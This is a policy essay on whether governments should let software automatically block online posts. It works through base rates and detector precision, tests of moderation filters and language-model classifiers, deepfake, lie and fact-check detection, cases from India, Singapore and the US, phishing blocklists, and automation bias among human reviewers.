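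Governments sometimes seek fast removal of content that does not involve sexual abuse or harassment. Officials defended India's shorter deadline by citing deepfakes that fuel such abuse, as well as threats to public order and national security. Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, noted that the text does not limit the deadline to deepfakes. Italy gives providers 30 minutes to block pirated football streams, because a match loses most of its value when it ends. President Trump vowed to use the Take It Down Act against unflattering speech about himself, according to Techdirt.

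A minister can make almost any speech sound urgent, since a rumour may start a riot tonight or a false claim may change tomorrow's vote. But a wrongful block can also do irreversible harm within minutes. If software blocks a true report of fraud on the eve of an election, restoring it two days later does not help people who have already voted. Whenever the public has an interest in seeing the material, both a slow block and a wrongful one can do harm, so the need for speed cannot by itself justify an automatic block.

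### Blocking first and reviewing soon after

Some people in India's technology industry favour a "stop-the-clock" rule, under which a platform would temporarily restrict disputed content while it reviewed the content more fully and the authorities had time to respond. For footage of an attack, this would be the one-hour hold already allowed under the middle position, and it would meet most of the need for fast blocking.

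A temporary block could also serve victims of intimate images better than the present American law, which lets a picture stay up for two days after a notice. The platform could hide the picture as soon as the notice arrived and use the 48 hours for a person to check it. Software could first confirm that the picture shows nudity or sexual activity, which it does fairly well, so that a false notice would not hide a speech or a news report. Unlike a hold on attack footage, this one should stay in place if the reviewers are late, because one hour back online could undo the protection. The law should penalize the platform for the late review instead.

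A temporary block suits only a small class of content. An official who spends five minutes on each item can review 12 an hour, so nine officials can keep up if software holds 100 items an hour. If it holds 10,000, the government needs more than 800 officials on duty at all times. With fewer, reviews will fall behind and the blocks will last until the speech no longer matters.

A platform could slow the spread of rumours and other disputed claims instead of blocking them. Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub, an Indian policy firm, told ThePrint that platforms and regulators should focus on limiting how widely content spreads. A platform could block reshares of a doubtful post for an hour while leaving it readable to anyone who looks for it. That would not protect the woman in an intimate image, because a single viewer could still save it and post it elsewhere.

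## How often automated detectors are wrong

Software that blocks posts within seconds makes mistakes just as quickly. Because nearly everything it screens is lawful, even a very accurate detector can silence more lawful speakers than unlawful ones.

### Ten million posts a day

Sensitivity is the share of unlawful posts that a detector catches (researchers also call it recall). Specificity is the share of lawful posts that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all screened posts that are unlawful. These three numbers determine precision, the share of flagged posts that really are unlawful. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *b* is the base rate, then

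precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction is the number of unlawful posts the detector catches, and the bottom is that number plus the false positives, the lawful posts it flags by mistake.

Suppose people in a country publish 10 million posts a day and 0.1 per cent of them are unlawful. That makes 10,000 unlawful posts and 9,990,000 lawful ones. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity catches 9,500 of the unlawful posts, and its specificity determines how many lawful posts it also flags.

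| Specificity | Unlawful posts flagged | Lawful posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,500 | 99,900 | about 9% |
| 99.9% | 9,500 | 9,990 | about 49% |
| 99.99% | 9,500 | 999 | about 90% |

If a ministry automatically blocks everything the first detector flags, it blocks more than ten lawful posts for each unlawful one. Even if the detector caught every unlawful post, still only about 9 per cent of the posts it flagged would be unlawful.

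The first detector judges 99 per cent of all posts correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Legislators should therefore ask for the specificity and the base rate.

### Twenty-eight lawful posts for one unlawful post

An operator can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose the ministry raises the threshold for blocking, which increases specificity from 99 to 99.99 per cent but reduces sensitivity from 95 to 60 per cent. The software now blocks 999 lawful posts a day instead of 99,900, but it misses 4,000 unlawful ones instead of 500.

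Going back to the lower threshold would catch 3,500 more unlawful posts and block 98,901 more lawful ones, or about 28 lawful posts for each additional unlawful one. Engineers can calculate this ratio, but they can't determine whether the tradeoff is acceptable. It might be for footage of an attack in progress, but it would be absurd for insults to a minister. A parliament could make the choice itself by setting a legal limit on how many lawful posts the software may block for each unlawful one.

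### Twitch's chat filter

AutoMod filters live chat on Twitch, a video-streaming platform, and lets each streamer choose how strict it should be. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it on private channels. They used chatbots to send more than 107,000 comments from four research collections and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked.

At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful comments and let 84 per cent of the harmless ones through. It relied heavily on slurs to detect hateful comments. When the researchers replaced the name of the group with a slur in 110 offensive comments that it had missed, it blocked all 110. Some small changes to spelling or spacing cut the share it caught from 100 per cent to 4 per cent.

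The researchers also chose 20 sensitive phrases and had a language model, GPT-4o, write harmless sentences around them, such as educational or empowering statements. Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of such words when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. Because the researchers deliberately chose phrases likely to trigger the filter, these figures are not error rates for ordinary chat. But they suggest that the errors would mainly affect people who discuss prejudice or belong to the groups it targets.

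The audit also shows how much the share of hateful comments in a test affects precision. Of the comments AutoMod blocked, 56 per cent were hateful, but so were about half of all the comments in the test. If only 0.1 per cent of comments were hateful, and AutoMod's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about one blocked comment in 700 would be hateful. AutoMod should do better than that on real chat, because one of the test's four collections consists of comments written to fool detectors. Even so, a supplier could quote the 56 per cent without mentioning that about half the test comments were hateful.

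### Language models and German criminal law

AutoMod applies a company's rules. In two German tests, language models judged whether posts broke criminal law, which is closer to the task a state would face.

*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) tested four openly available models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13 per cent of which amounted to criminal insult or defamation. Two of the paper's three authors work for a German government office that provides technology to the security services. The best model, Gemma-4 26B, caught 74 per cent of the criminal tweets, but only 44.5 per cent of the tweets it flagged were criminal. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the non-criminal tweets. If only 0.1 per cent of tweets were criminal and the model's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 190 would be correct.

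OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a larger model than Gemma, scored 0.440 on a measure that weighs criminal and lawful tweets equally when it was given only the numbers and titles of the offences and no examples. Gemma scored 0.733 with detailed legal instructions and examples. The comparison isn't fair because the models received different instructions, but it shows that a powerful model needs more than the name of a law. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such systems to decide which posts people should look at first, not to moderate on their own.

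All four models flagged too much. Von Cossel (2026) writes in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* that language models tend to confuse offensive speech with illegal speech. In one German collection, toxic posts outnumbered illegal ones by about nine to one, so even if a detector identified toxicity perfectly, about eight of every nine posts it flagged would be legal. A reader without legal training would probably also misjudge one post in the study, which calls ethnic Germans a "degenerate subhuman race" who deserve to be wiped out. Von Cossel argues that it is not criminal incitement under the provision in question, because Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion.

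Von Cossel tested a remedy in which a legal researcher split the German law on incitement to hatred into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the post attacks a protected group. The language model answered each question, and a fixed formula combined the answers. With the model Mistral Large, precision rose from 35 per cent under a simple instruction to 86 per cent, while sensitivity stayed at 89 per cent. Wrongful flags fell by more than 90 per cent. The method took about eight hours of a lawyer's work.

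The result is impressive but less reliable than it looks. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method. The method worked badly with some models, and with GPT-5 mini it missed 86 per cent of the unlawful posts. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the best precision was 62 per cent, although only nine of those posts were unlawful, so a single mistake changes the figures a lot. The main result implies a specificity of nearly 99 per cent, but if 0.1 per cent of posts were unlawful, even a specificity of 99 per cent would give a precision of only about 8 per cent.

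### One day of tweets in eight languages

In most test collections, the share of hateful or unlawful posts is far higher than in what people normally publish. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* by drawing random samples from every public tweet posted on one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled the samples in eight languages according to Twitter's own rules. Of 240,000 tweets, 706 (0.29 per cent) were hateful.

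No threshold gave both high precision and high sensitivity in any of the languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was given a written definition of hate speech, caught a large share of the hateful tweets only with very low precision. The other classifiers gave each tweet a score, and the highest-scoring 3.2 per cent contained about half of the hateful tweets. If a government blocked all the tweets in that group, about 95 of every 100 it removed would not be hateful. Many of the false positives were rude but did not attack a protected group, and others quoted hateful speech to discuss it.

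Tonneau and colleagues compared the languages by average precision, which summarizes a detector's precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best detector for each language scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. A vague rule is unlikely to explain the Turkish score, because people could apply the rule to Turkish tweets and agreed with each other more than the annotators in any of the other seven languages.

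Perspective API, the best classifier in all eight languages, is now being retired as platforms turn to language models. Those models have similar trouble with some communities' speech. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language-model systems, mostly older ones, on 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. Members of those communities had judged whether each use was hostile. No system agreed with them reliably, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

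High overall specificity can hide this kind of failure. Suppose 2 per cent of the country's lawful posts are in a minority dialect, and the detector's specificity is 99 per cent for those posts and 99.99 per cent for the rest. Overall specificity is then 99.97 per cent, but two-thirds of the wrongly flagged posts are in the dialect.

### The leaked figures on Arabic

The best-known figure on wrongful removals is several years old and hard to interpret. It comes from internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. EFF writes that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. But MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same percentage to human moderators flagging inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content.

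Taken literally, either version would mean that Facebook flagged or deleted most of the harmless Arabic posts on its platform, which is hard to believe. The figure more likely means that 77 per cent of the removals were wrong, a precision of 23 per cent. That would be very poor, but most Arabic posts could still have stayed up.

Facebook found that it had made a mistake in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed, according to Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). People who appeal are not typical, so the error rate for all removals could have been higher or lower. In May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem, because its algorithms had misidentified the name as a militant group's.

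It may matter less than it seems whether people or software made the 77 per cent of errors, because software trained on reviewers' decisions repeats their mistakes much faster. The Intercept (2022) quoted a report that found Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers had learned from the decisions of reviewers who often lacked the language skills and cultural knowledge to judge it.

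These figures describe older systems and should not be taken as the error rate of a language model in late 2026. But problems with Arabic have continued since then. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) mentions a case in which faulty automatic translation turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands.

### False matches between files

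Hash-matching compares fingerprints of files, so it makes different mistakes from a classifier. An exact fingerprint almost never matches a different file, but anyone can evade it by changing a single pixel. Looser fingerprints also catch altered copies, but they sometimes match an unrelated picture.

How often software wrongly matches unrelated pictures depends on how close a match it requires and how long the list of banned files is. Suppose two unrelated pictures match once in a trillion comparisons. Software that checks 10 million uploads a day against a list of a million banned files would make 10 trillion comparisons and produce about ten false matches a day. Legislators should therefore ask whether a supplier's error rate is per comparison or per upload, since the two differ here by a factor of a million.

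Ten errors in 10 million uploads would be a far lower error rate than that of any classifier described above. But a false-match rate doesn't count lawful posts that are removed because they contain correctly matched material, such as the reporter's excerpt from a propaganda video. The Global Network Initiative calls such removals routine but does not estimate how many there are, and only someone who looks at the posts can count them. This omission hardly matters for copies of child abuse images, but for terrorist propaganda, the uncounted cases could be most of the wrongful removals.

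### Posts without an agreed answer

A test scores the software against correct answers, and people often disagree about what those are. The two annotators in von Cossel's study disagreed about whether 132 of the 1,000 posts were unlawful, and the main test left those posts out. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a government screening a country's speech cannot leave out the difficult posts, so precision in real use is probably lower than the published figure.

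Tonneau and colleagues kept the tweets their annotators disagreed on and labelled them by majority vote. Agreement between annotators was 0.50, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of GPT-5.1's apparent errors may therefore be on tweets that reasonable people would label differently. Courts decide authoritatively whether a post is insult or incitement, but they have ruled on only a tiny fraction of posts.

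This disagreement supports both sides, because detectors may be more accurate than their scores indicate, but a state that automatically blocks a disputed post decides a legal question without a hearing.

### The accuracy a state would need

Supporters of automation can rightly reply that detectors are improving quickly. An early study, *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), trained a model directly to recognize posts punishable under EU rules. The model caught 28 per cent of them, with a precision of 69 per cent. A version that judged the target and the conduct separately caught 43 per cent, but with a precision of only 41 per cent. Von Cossel's best system caught 89 per cent with a precision of 86 per cent, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Leading language models also did better than AutoMod when Shukla and colleagues gave them Twitch's guidelines. None of these studies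 tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better still.

A government can work out in advance how good a detector has to be. If *p* is the precision it wants, then

required specificity = 1 − (*s* × *b* × (1 − *p*)) / (*p* × (1 − *b*))

The table uses this formula to give the largest share of lawful posts that a detector with 95 per cent sensitivity may wrongly flag.

| Base rate | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
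|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 85 | 1 in 940 |
| 1% | 1 in 940 | 1 in 10,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 1,040,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector needs a specificity of about 99.999 per cent to reach 99 per cent precision, which means wrongly flagging only about one lawful post in 100,000. It would still wrongly block 96 posts a day in the example country, or about 35,000 a year. Von Cossel's best system wrongly flagged more than one lawful post in a hundred. The test posts were much harder to classify than everyday messages, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large.

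A state can also make the task easier by screening fewer posts. If it checks only posts that users have reported, and one in ten of those is unlawful, the tolerable error rate rises from one in 104,000 lawful posts to one in 940. But some of the worst material may go unreported, and organized groups can report their opponents.

Another option is to have a second detector check everything the first one flags. In the original example, the first detector flags 9,500 unlawful posts and 99,900 lawful ones. If the second has the same sensitivity and specificity and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 9,025 unlawful posts and 999 lawful ones, and precision rises from 9 to 90 per cent. But two models trained on similar data will often misclassify the same joke or quotation. If the second detector clears only half of the first one's false positives, precision reaches 15 per cent. Von Cossel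 proposes a similar sequence in which a cheap model searches, the question-based method checks its results, and a legal expert reviews what remains.

Test collections are too small to prove that a detector is good enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one lawful post in 104,000, testers would need to run it on about 312,000 lawful posts without a mistake. Measuring precision directly requires judging far fewer posts. The ministry could run the detector on live posts for a month without blocking anything, and have independent lawyers judge a random sample of 1,000 flagged posts. If 400 were lawful, parliament would know before anyone was silenced that about 40 per cent of the blocks would be wrong. The trial would have to cover each language and offence separately, because a detector that works for threats in French may fail on insults in Turkish.

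## Detecting deception: false claims, deepfakes and scams

Deception is harder to detect than a threat or an insult, because the evidence for it usually lies outside the post. Suppose a man writes that a bank is about to collapse. If the bank is sound, his statement is false, and if he knows that, he has lied. He might add an AI-generated video of the bank's chairwoman in tears, which is synthetic media, or a link to a "savings rescue" page that collects passwords, which is fraud.

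False claims, deepfakes and scams can each occur without the others. Someone who spreads a false rumour may sincerely believe it, a generated video can illustrate a true report, and a fraudster can use genuine photographs. Detectors measure something different in each case, and it is never quite what a prosecutor or regulator would have to prove.

| Kind | What a detector measures | What the state would have to prove |
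|---|---|---|
| False statement | Whether the sources it finds agree with the text | That the statement is false and, usually, that it does some particular harm |
| Lie | How closely words, voice or face resemble those of people labelled as liars | That the speaker knew the truth or meant to deceive |
| Synthetic or altered media | Traces that generating or editing software leaves in a file | That it shows something that never happened and that viewers would believe it |
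| Fraud | Signs such as a bank's logo at an address the bank does not own | That someone used a falsehood dishonestly to get money or data |

The gap is narrowest for fraud, where much of the proof is visible on the page, and widest for lies, where the proof depends on what the speaker believed.

### Fake pictures and videos

Detectors do best on still images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult, such as face swaps and photographs that a phone's AI editor had changed in one spot. The best detector, a commercial product, was right 96 per cent of the time, but labelling every image fake would have scored 79 per cent, because only 21 were genuine. The product wrongly labelled three of those 21 as fake.

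Results on real political material are similar for images and much worse for video. For *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues collected images and videos that had circulated on social media. The best commercial tool classified 93.5 per cent of the images correctly, although its figures imply that it labelled four of 32 genuine ones fake. On video, the best commercial tool was right 77.3 per cent of the time, which is lower than the roughly 81.5 per cent it would have achieved by labelling every video fake.

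Newer tests on video are even more discouraging. In *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Luan and colleagues ran 18 publicly available detectors on 10,000 videos, compressed as social networks compress reposts. With each detector set to flag only 1 per cent of genuine videos, none caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes. On a day with 100 fakes among 100,000 videos, such a detector would catch at most 15 fakes and wrongly flag about 1,000 genuine videos. Compression erases the faint traces that many detectors look for. One detector that had worked well on clean files was close to guessing after they had been compressed five times. The test did not include commercial tools, which might do better.

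Human reviewers also miss many deepfakes. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking to an audience, a camera or an interviewer. The volunteers recognized 76 per cent of the real clips but only 52.6 per cent of the fakes. The best detector gave a fake a higher score than a real clip about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Old training data was part of the problem. After the researchers retrained that detector on one newer generator's videos, the figure was above 93 per cent for three of the four commercial generators. Training it on a different generator's videos made it slightly worse overall, so a ministry could not rely on retraining to keep up with new generators.

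General-purpose chatbots give inconsistent results. In the test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 ranked fake political images above genuine ones almost 97 per cent of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did worse than chance on the degraded images of a 2026 detection contest, according to *LOGER* (2026). GPT-5 probably did better partly because it can search the web, and fact-checkers had already written about many of the political fakes. Searching would not help with a video too new for fact-checkers to have covered.

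Even a perfect detector of AI-generated video would not detect deception. It would correctly flag as AI-generated a speech that a candidate had openly used AI to dub into a second language, but it would not flag real footage of an old flood with a caption saying the flood happened today.

### Software that looks for liars

Some software is supposed to recognize a lie from the speaker's words, voice or face. It actually infers the speaker's state of mind from their resemblance to people whom researchers had labelled as liars.

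Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled the results of 3,653 models that tried to detect lies from words alone. The models' average accuracy, adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies, was 74.4 per cent. Large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods, but the search for studies ended in March 2025, so it missed the newest models. People are right only about 54 per cent of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), so the software might give an investigator a useful hint.

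Even 74.4 per cent may be too high. Only about one report in eight used statements that researchers could verify. For the most often reused collection, researchers took genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid people on another website to write fake ones, so a program could succeed by telling the two sources apart. When nine in ten statements were of one kind, the models were right less often than someone who always gave the more common answer.

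Detecting lies from faces and voices is no easier. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect lies in recordings from a different source than the training material. The winner was right 71.35 per cent of the time and the runner-up 57.6 per cent. The runner-up's very low score on a second measure implies that it gave nearly every speaker the same verdict. Some of the training clips came from real trials, and their labels depended on the outcome of the case. Software trained on these clips is therefore trained to identify people the courts disbelieved, including any innocent people they convicted.

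A state could not fairly treat a score from software that screens public posts as proof that a speaker meant to deceive. Proving intent would require ordinary evidence, such as a private message in which the speaker admits knowing the truth, and the software does not have that evidence.

### Checking a claim against sources

A claim-checker searches for documents about a statement and compares the statement with them. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave language models the working methods of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP and tested them on 491 real claims. The models had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. The best model was right 76.9 per cent of the time, although its low average score across the four verdicts implies that it often failed on the rarer ones.

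The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. But it was also easier than real life, because professional fact-checkers had already picked out the claims as worth checking, and the documents the software searched contained the evidence it needed.

Success on one subject also doesn't reliably predict success on another. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues report that the system that did best on expert-written scientific claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The most accurate models on the climate claims saw no evidence, so they must have been guessing from the wording. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the researchers supplied the right evidence, so the main difficulty is finding it.

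Better search will solve part of that problem, but sometimes no independent evidence exists yet. If a nurse posts that her hospital has run out of oxygen and the health ministry denies it, the software may find only the denial and mark her warning as refuted. A state that blocked refuted claims would then block her post on the basis of its own denial.

### When the claim is about the government

The nurse's case shows why it is dangerous to let the state judge what is true. A ministry can rebut a false report about its hospitals by letting reporters in, so it has more reason to suppress a true report. Still, the best argument for consulting the ministry is that it may be the only body that knows how much oxygen it bought.

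Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest US military award. Nobody disputed that this was a lie. A federal law made such claims a crime, but the US Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

Four of the six justices held that falsity alone does not cause speech to lose its constitutional protection. Governments may punish fraud, perjury and defamation because they do harm beyond the falsehood itself. If a false claim were enough, the government could list subjects on which false statements were crimes. The four also suggested a milder remedy, a public database of medal recipients in which anyone could look Alvarez up. The other two justices agreed with the result but thought a narrower law might survive.

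The three dissenters saw no value in lies about medals, but even they warned against making the state the arbiter of truth in matters such as history and religion. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law, close to a ban on fraud, which covers people who falsely claim a medal to get money or some other tangible benefit.

In April 2023, India amended its internet rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that the government's own fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading", according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. A platform that left such a post up risked losing its legal protection from liability for what users write. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and a magazine association challenged the rule.

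In *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*, two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, and a third decided against the government that September, according to Bar and Bench's *Kunal Kamra*. The third judge found the words "fake, false or misleading" too vague. He also held that the state has no duty to ensure citizens receive only information its unit considers true, and saw no reason to treat a statement differently online than in print.

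The government has appealed, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the High Court's ruling in the meantime. The government says that the country needs protection from fake content and that the rule was never meant to curb humour, satire or criticism. When Kamra and the editors asked at a hearing in March 2026 who decides what is fake, it answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance*. Even if that answer is sincere, a comedian cannot tell from it which jokes are safe.

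The ruling left the government free to reply to its critics. Its press bureau's fact-check unit has published 2,913 checks, Lokmat Times reported in April. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reports that in August the unit called an article misleading. The article had said that Meta automated blocking to meet the government's three-hour deadline and that blocks surged during protests in Delhi. The unit may have been right, but The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* reports users' complaints that Instagram had taken down posts supporting student protests. Readers can compare the two accounts only because the unit could not make platforms remove the one it disputed.

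### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore lets ministers decide what is false but usually leaves the post up. Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) of 2019, a minister who finds a false statement of fact and thinks acting on it is in the public interest can order a correction direction. The recipient must then publish a notice that directs readers to the government's version. Gov.sg's *Additional Clarifications* explains that the recipient does not have to edit or delete the post and that the direction carries no criminal penalty. Ignoring the direction, however, is an offence.

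The Singapore government's main reason for intervening is speed. Its digital ministry told parliament in April 2026 that falsehoods spread quickly, can polarize societies and undermine trust in institutions (MDDI, 2026). The ministry was answering a question about an order that also required a correction to be printed in a newspaper. The early record gives its reasoning some support, as 21 of 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned COVID-19, according to the POFMA Office's *Tabulation of POFMA cases and actions*.

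Critics object that ministers can judge posts about their own departments. One of the first orders, in 2019, went to an opposition politician who had criticized the management of state investments. Recipients must display the government's statement beside their own words even if they think the statement is untrue. They can go to court, but only after asking the minister to reconsider, and the order applies in the meantime. The Act also allows harsher measures, such as access-blocking orders, and the POFMA Office's *Media Centre* lists one that a minister requested in November 2025.

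A wrongful correction does less damage than a wrongful block because the public can still read the original and decide that the minister is wrong. The law would be much easier to defend if an independent body issued the corrections and had to prove promptly in court that the statement was false whenever a recipient objected.

### A page that imitates a bank

Many people who oppose automatic blocking accept it for phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. Since 2020, Poland's computer emergency team has published a list of fraudulent domains, which telecoms companies block. In Belgium, people forward suspicious messages to the national cybersecurity centre, and internet providers show a warning page to anyone who clicks a link on the centre's list.

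Blocklists of scam sites are acceptable for reasons that rarely apply to other speech. A fake login page contributes nothing to public debate, and a victim can lose their savings within minutes of opening it. The bank can immediately confirm whether it owns the address, so nobody has to rely on the government's opinion. When a block shows a warning page, visitors know what has happened, and the owner of a wrongly listed site soon hears from customers.

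Software alone is still mediocre at detecting phishing. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the language model Qwen caught 65 per cent of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless ones. It gave uncertain results for nearly 30 per cent of the phishing sites. A national blocklist could do better by combining such a model with banks' records of their web addresses.

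Fraudsters can create pages faster than analysts can open them, even if each check takes only a minute. Requiring a person to approve every block would therefore leave some scam pages up during their first hours, when they may do most of their damage. A judge would be slower still, and a hearing would be pointless because the fraudster will not come. His failure to contest a block is stronger evidence that it was justified than the silence of the film exhibitors in *Freedman* was.

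Both the middle position and the argument from speed therefore support an immediate automatic block if the page asks for a password and the bank says the address isn't its own. The password condition protects a campaigner who puts the bank's logo on a protest site. Criminals also hide fake pages on honest companies' hacked websites, so the blocklist should name the specific page, not the whole site, where the technology allows it. The block should also expire unless someone renews it.

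### A candidate who has not withdrawn

In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly leaving the race. She denounced it and won. If a similar video of a candidate appeared on polling day, a denial might come too late for people who had already stayed at home.

The need for speed is a strong argument for automated blocking here, but the detectors are weak. A detector set to block only when highly confident would probably miss the fake withdrawal video, while one with a lower threshold could block the candidate's real appeal to voters that afternoon. Candidates also do sometimes withdraw, and a rival could get the genuine announcement blocked by calling it fake.

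Calling the candidate would establish whether the video is fake faster and more reliably than any analysis of its pixels. A person should therefore make the decision, provided they don't work for a minister who is running in the election. An independent electoral commission could confirm with the candidate that the video is fake, order its removal within the hour and let software remove identical copies. News reports that show an excerpt to expose the fake would need a separate check.

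If a court is to decide, a judge could stay on duty until the polls close. France has had a fast court procedure against false election claims since 2018, but it gives the judge 48 hours, which is too long on election day. The commission could act first and go to the judge the same afternoon. Until the commission has reached the candidate, the platform should label the video as disputed and stop people from resharing it.

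### A sincere mistake and a joke

A mother writes that garlic oil cured her son's ear infection and that other parents should skip the antibiotics. She believes it, so there is no lie to detect, but a claim-checker might correctly report that her post contradicts medical sources.

Blocking her post would still be a mistake, because official medical advice changes. In early 2020, health authorities in several countries told healthy people not to wear masks, then recommended masks within months. Software that enforced the first advice would have removed early posts recommending masks. An official reading each post would have removed them too, but more slowly. A court could at least require evidence of harm, but a doctor's reply to the mother's post would do more good than a lawsuit against her.

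Supporters of fast blocking have a better case when a false cure kills quickly. In Iran in 2020, hundreds of people died after drinking methanol, some because they believed alcohol protected against the coronavirus. A health authority could reasonably order the removal of posts that tell people to drink it, with a judge reviewing the order within days, and software could then remove exact copies. The state would only have to prove that drinking methanol is dangerous, which is easy, and not what the people who posted the advice believed.

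Automated systems can wrongly block satire even when their detectors are accurate. Suppose a comedian publishes an AI-generated video in which the finance minister announces a tax on laughter. A deepfake detector correctly finds that the video is synthetic, and a claim-checker correctly finds that no such tax exists. Software that combined the two results would block the video with high confidence, even though it is a joke.

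A modern language model would probably recognize this joke. But satire often works by sounding plausible, and somebody may repost the clip without the comedian's name and fool people who have never heard of him. An official could misjudge it too. Under the middle position, a court would decide, as with an insult to a minister. Labeling the video as generated satire would protect most viewers and do the comedian little harm.

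### Labels, corrections and delays

Labels on generated media depend on the companies that make the generators. Google embeds invisible watermarks in its output, OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its images, and EU law has required marking since August 2026, according to *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026). India's 2026 rules on synthetic media also rely on labels. But a propagandist can use a generator that adds no mark, and watermarks may not survive changes to the model that produces them.

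Lin and colleagues warn that people may come to trust posts without labels, including crude edits and real pictures with false captions. A label should therefore describe only what the platform knows, such as "made with AI" or "the candidate denies this", and should not imply that unlabeled posts are true.

Corrections work best when the audience has time to read them and the original does no immediate damage, as with the mother's garlic oil. Unlike a block, which removes one version, a correction lets readers see both and look for evidence against either, which makes the state's own mistakes easier to find.

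Delaying reshares of a post makes sense when someone can soon confirm or refute its claim. An hour's delay, for example, gives a political candidate time to respond to a claim about her. But if the post is a nurse's warning about oxygen supplies, people could die because of the same delay, so a platform should not slow a post merely because a ministry has denied it.

None of these measures is enough against the fake bank page. Web browsers often show a warning that visitors can click past, which leaves the choice to them and limits the harm from a false alarm. But a scammer may be on the phone telling them which button to press. Once the bank has confirmed that the page is fake, visitors should not be able to click past the warning.

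## Whether human reviewers really check the machine

A reviewer protects the author of a lawful post only by releasing the post after the software wrongly flags it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, makes reviewers less likely to do so. If the bias is strong, requiring a person to approve every block could add cost and delay but barely change which posts are blocked.

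*Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies how AI systems rely on software tools and draws on research about people. It distinguishes errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, when someone misses a problem the machine did not point out. An official who approves a mistaken flag makes an error of commission and blocks a lawful post. People can also trust a machine too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms. A reviewer who has stopped believing the flags may release threats along with wrongly flagged jokes.

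### Experiments with wrong advice

The size of the problem varies widely between experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. In both groups, fewer than one decision in ten followed incorrect advice from an AI system. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a threshold, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7 per cent, but this is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, though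 it seemed to make them larger.

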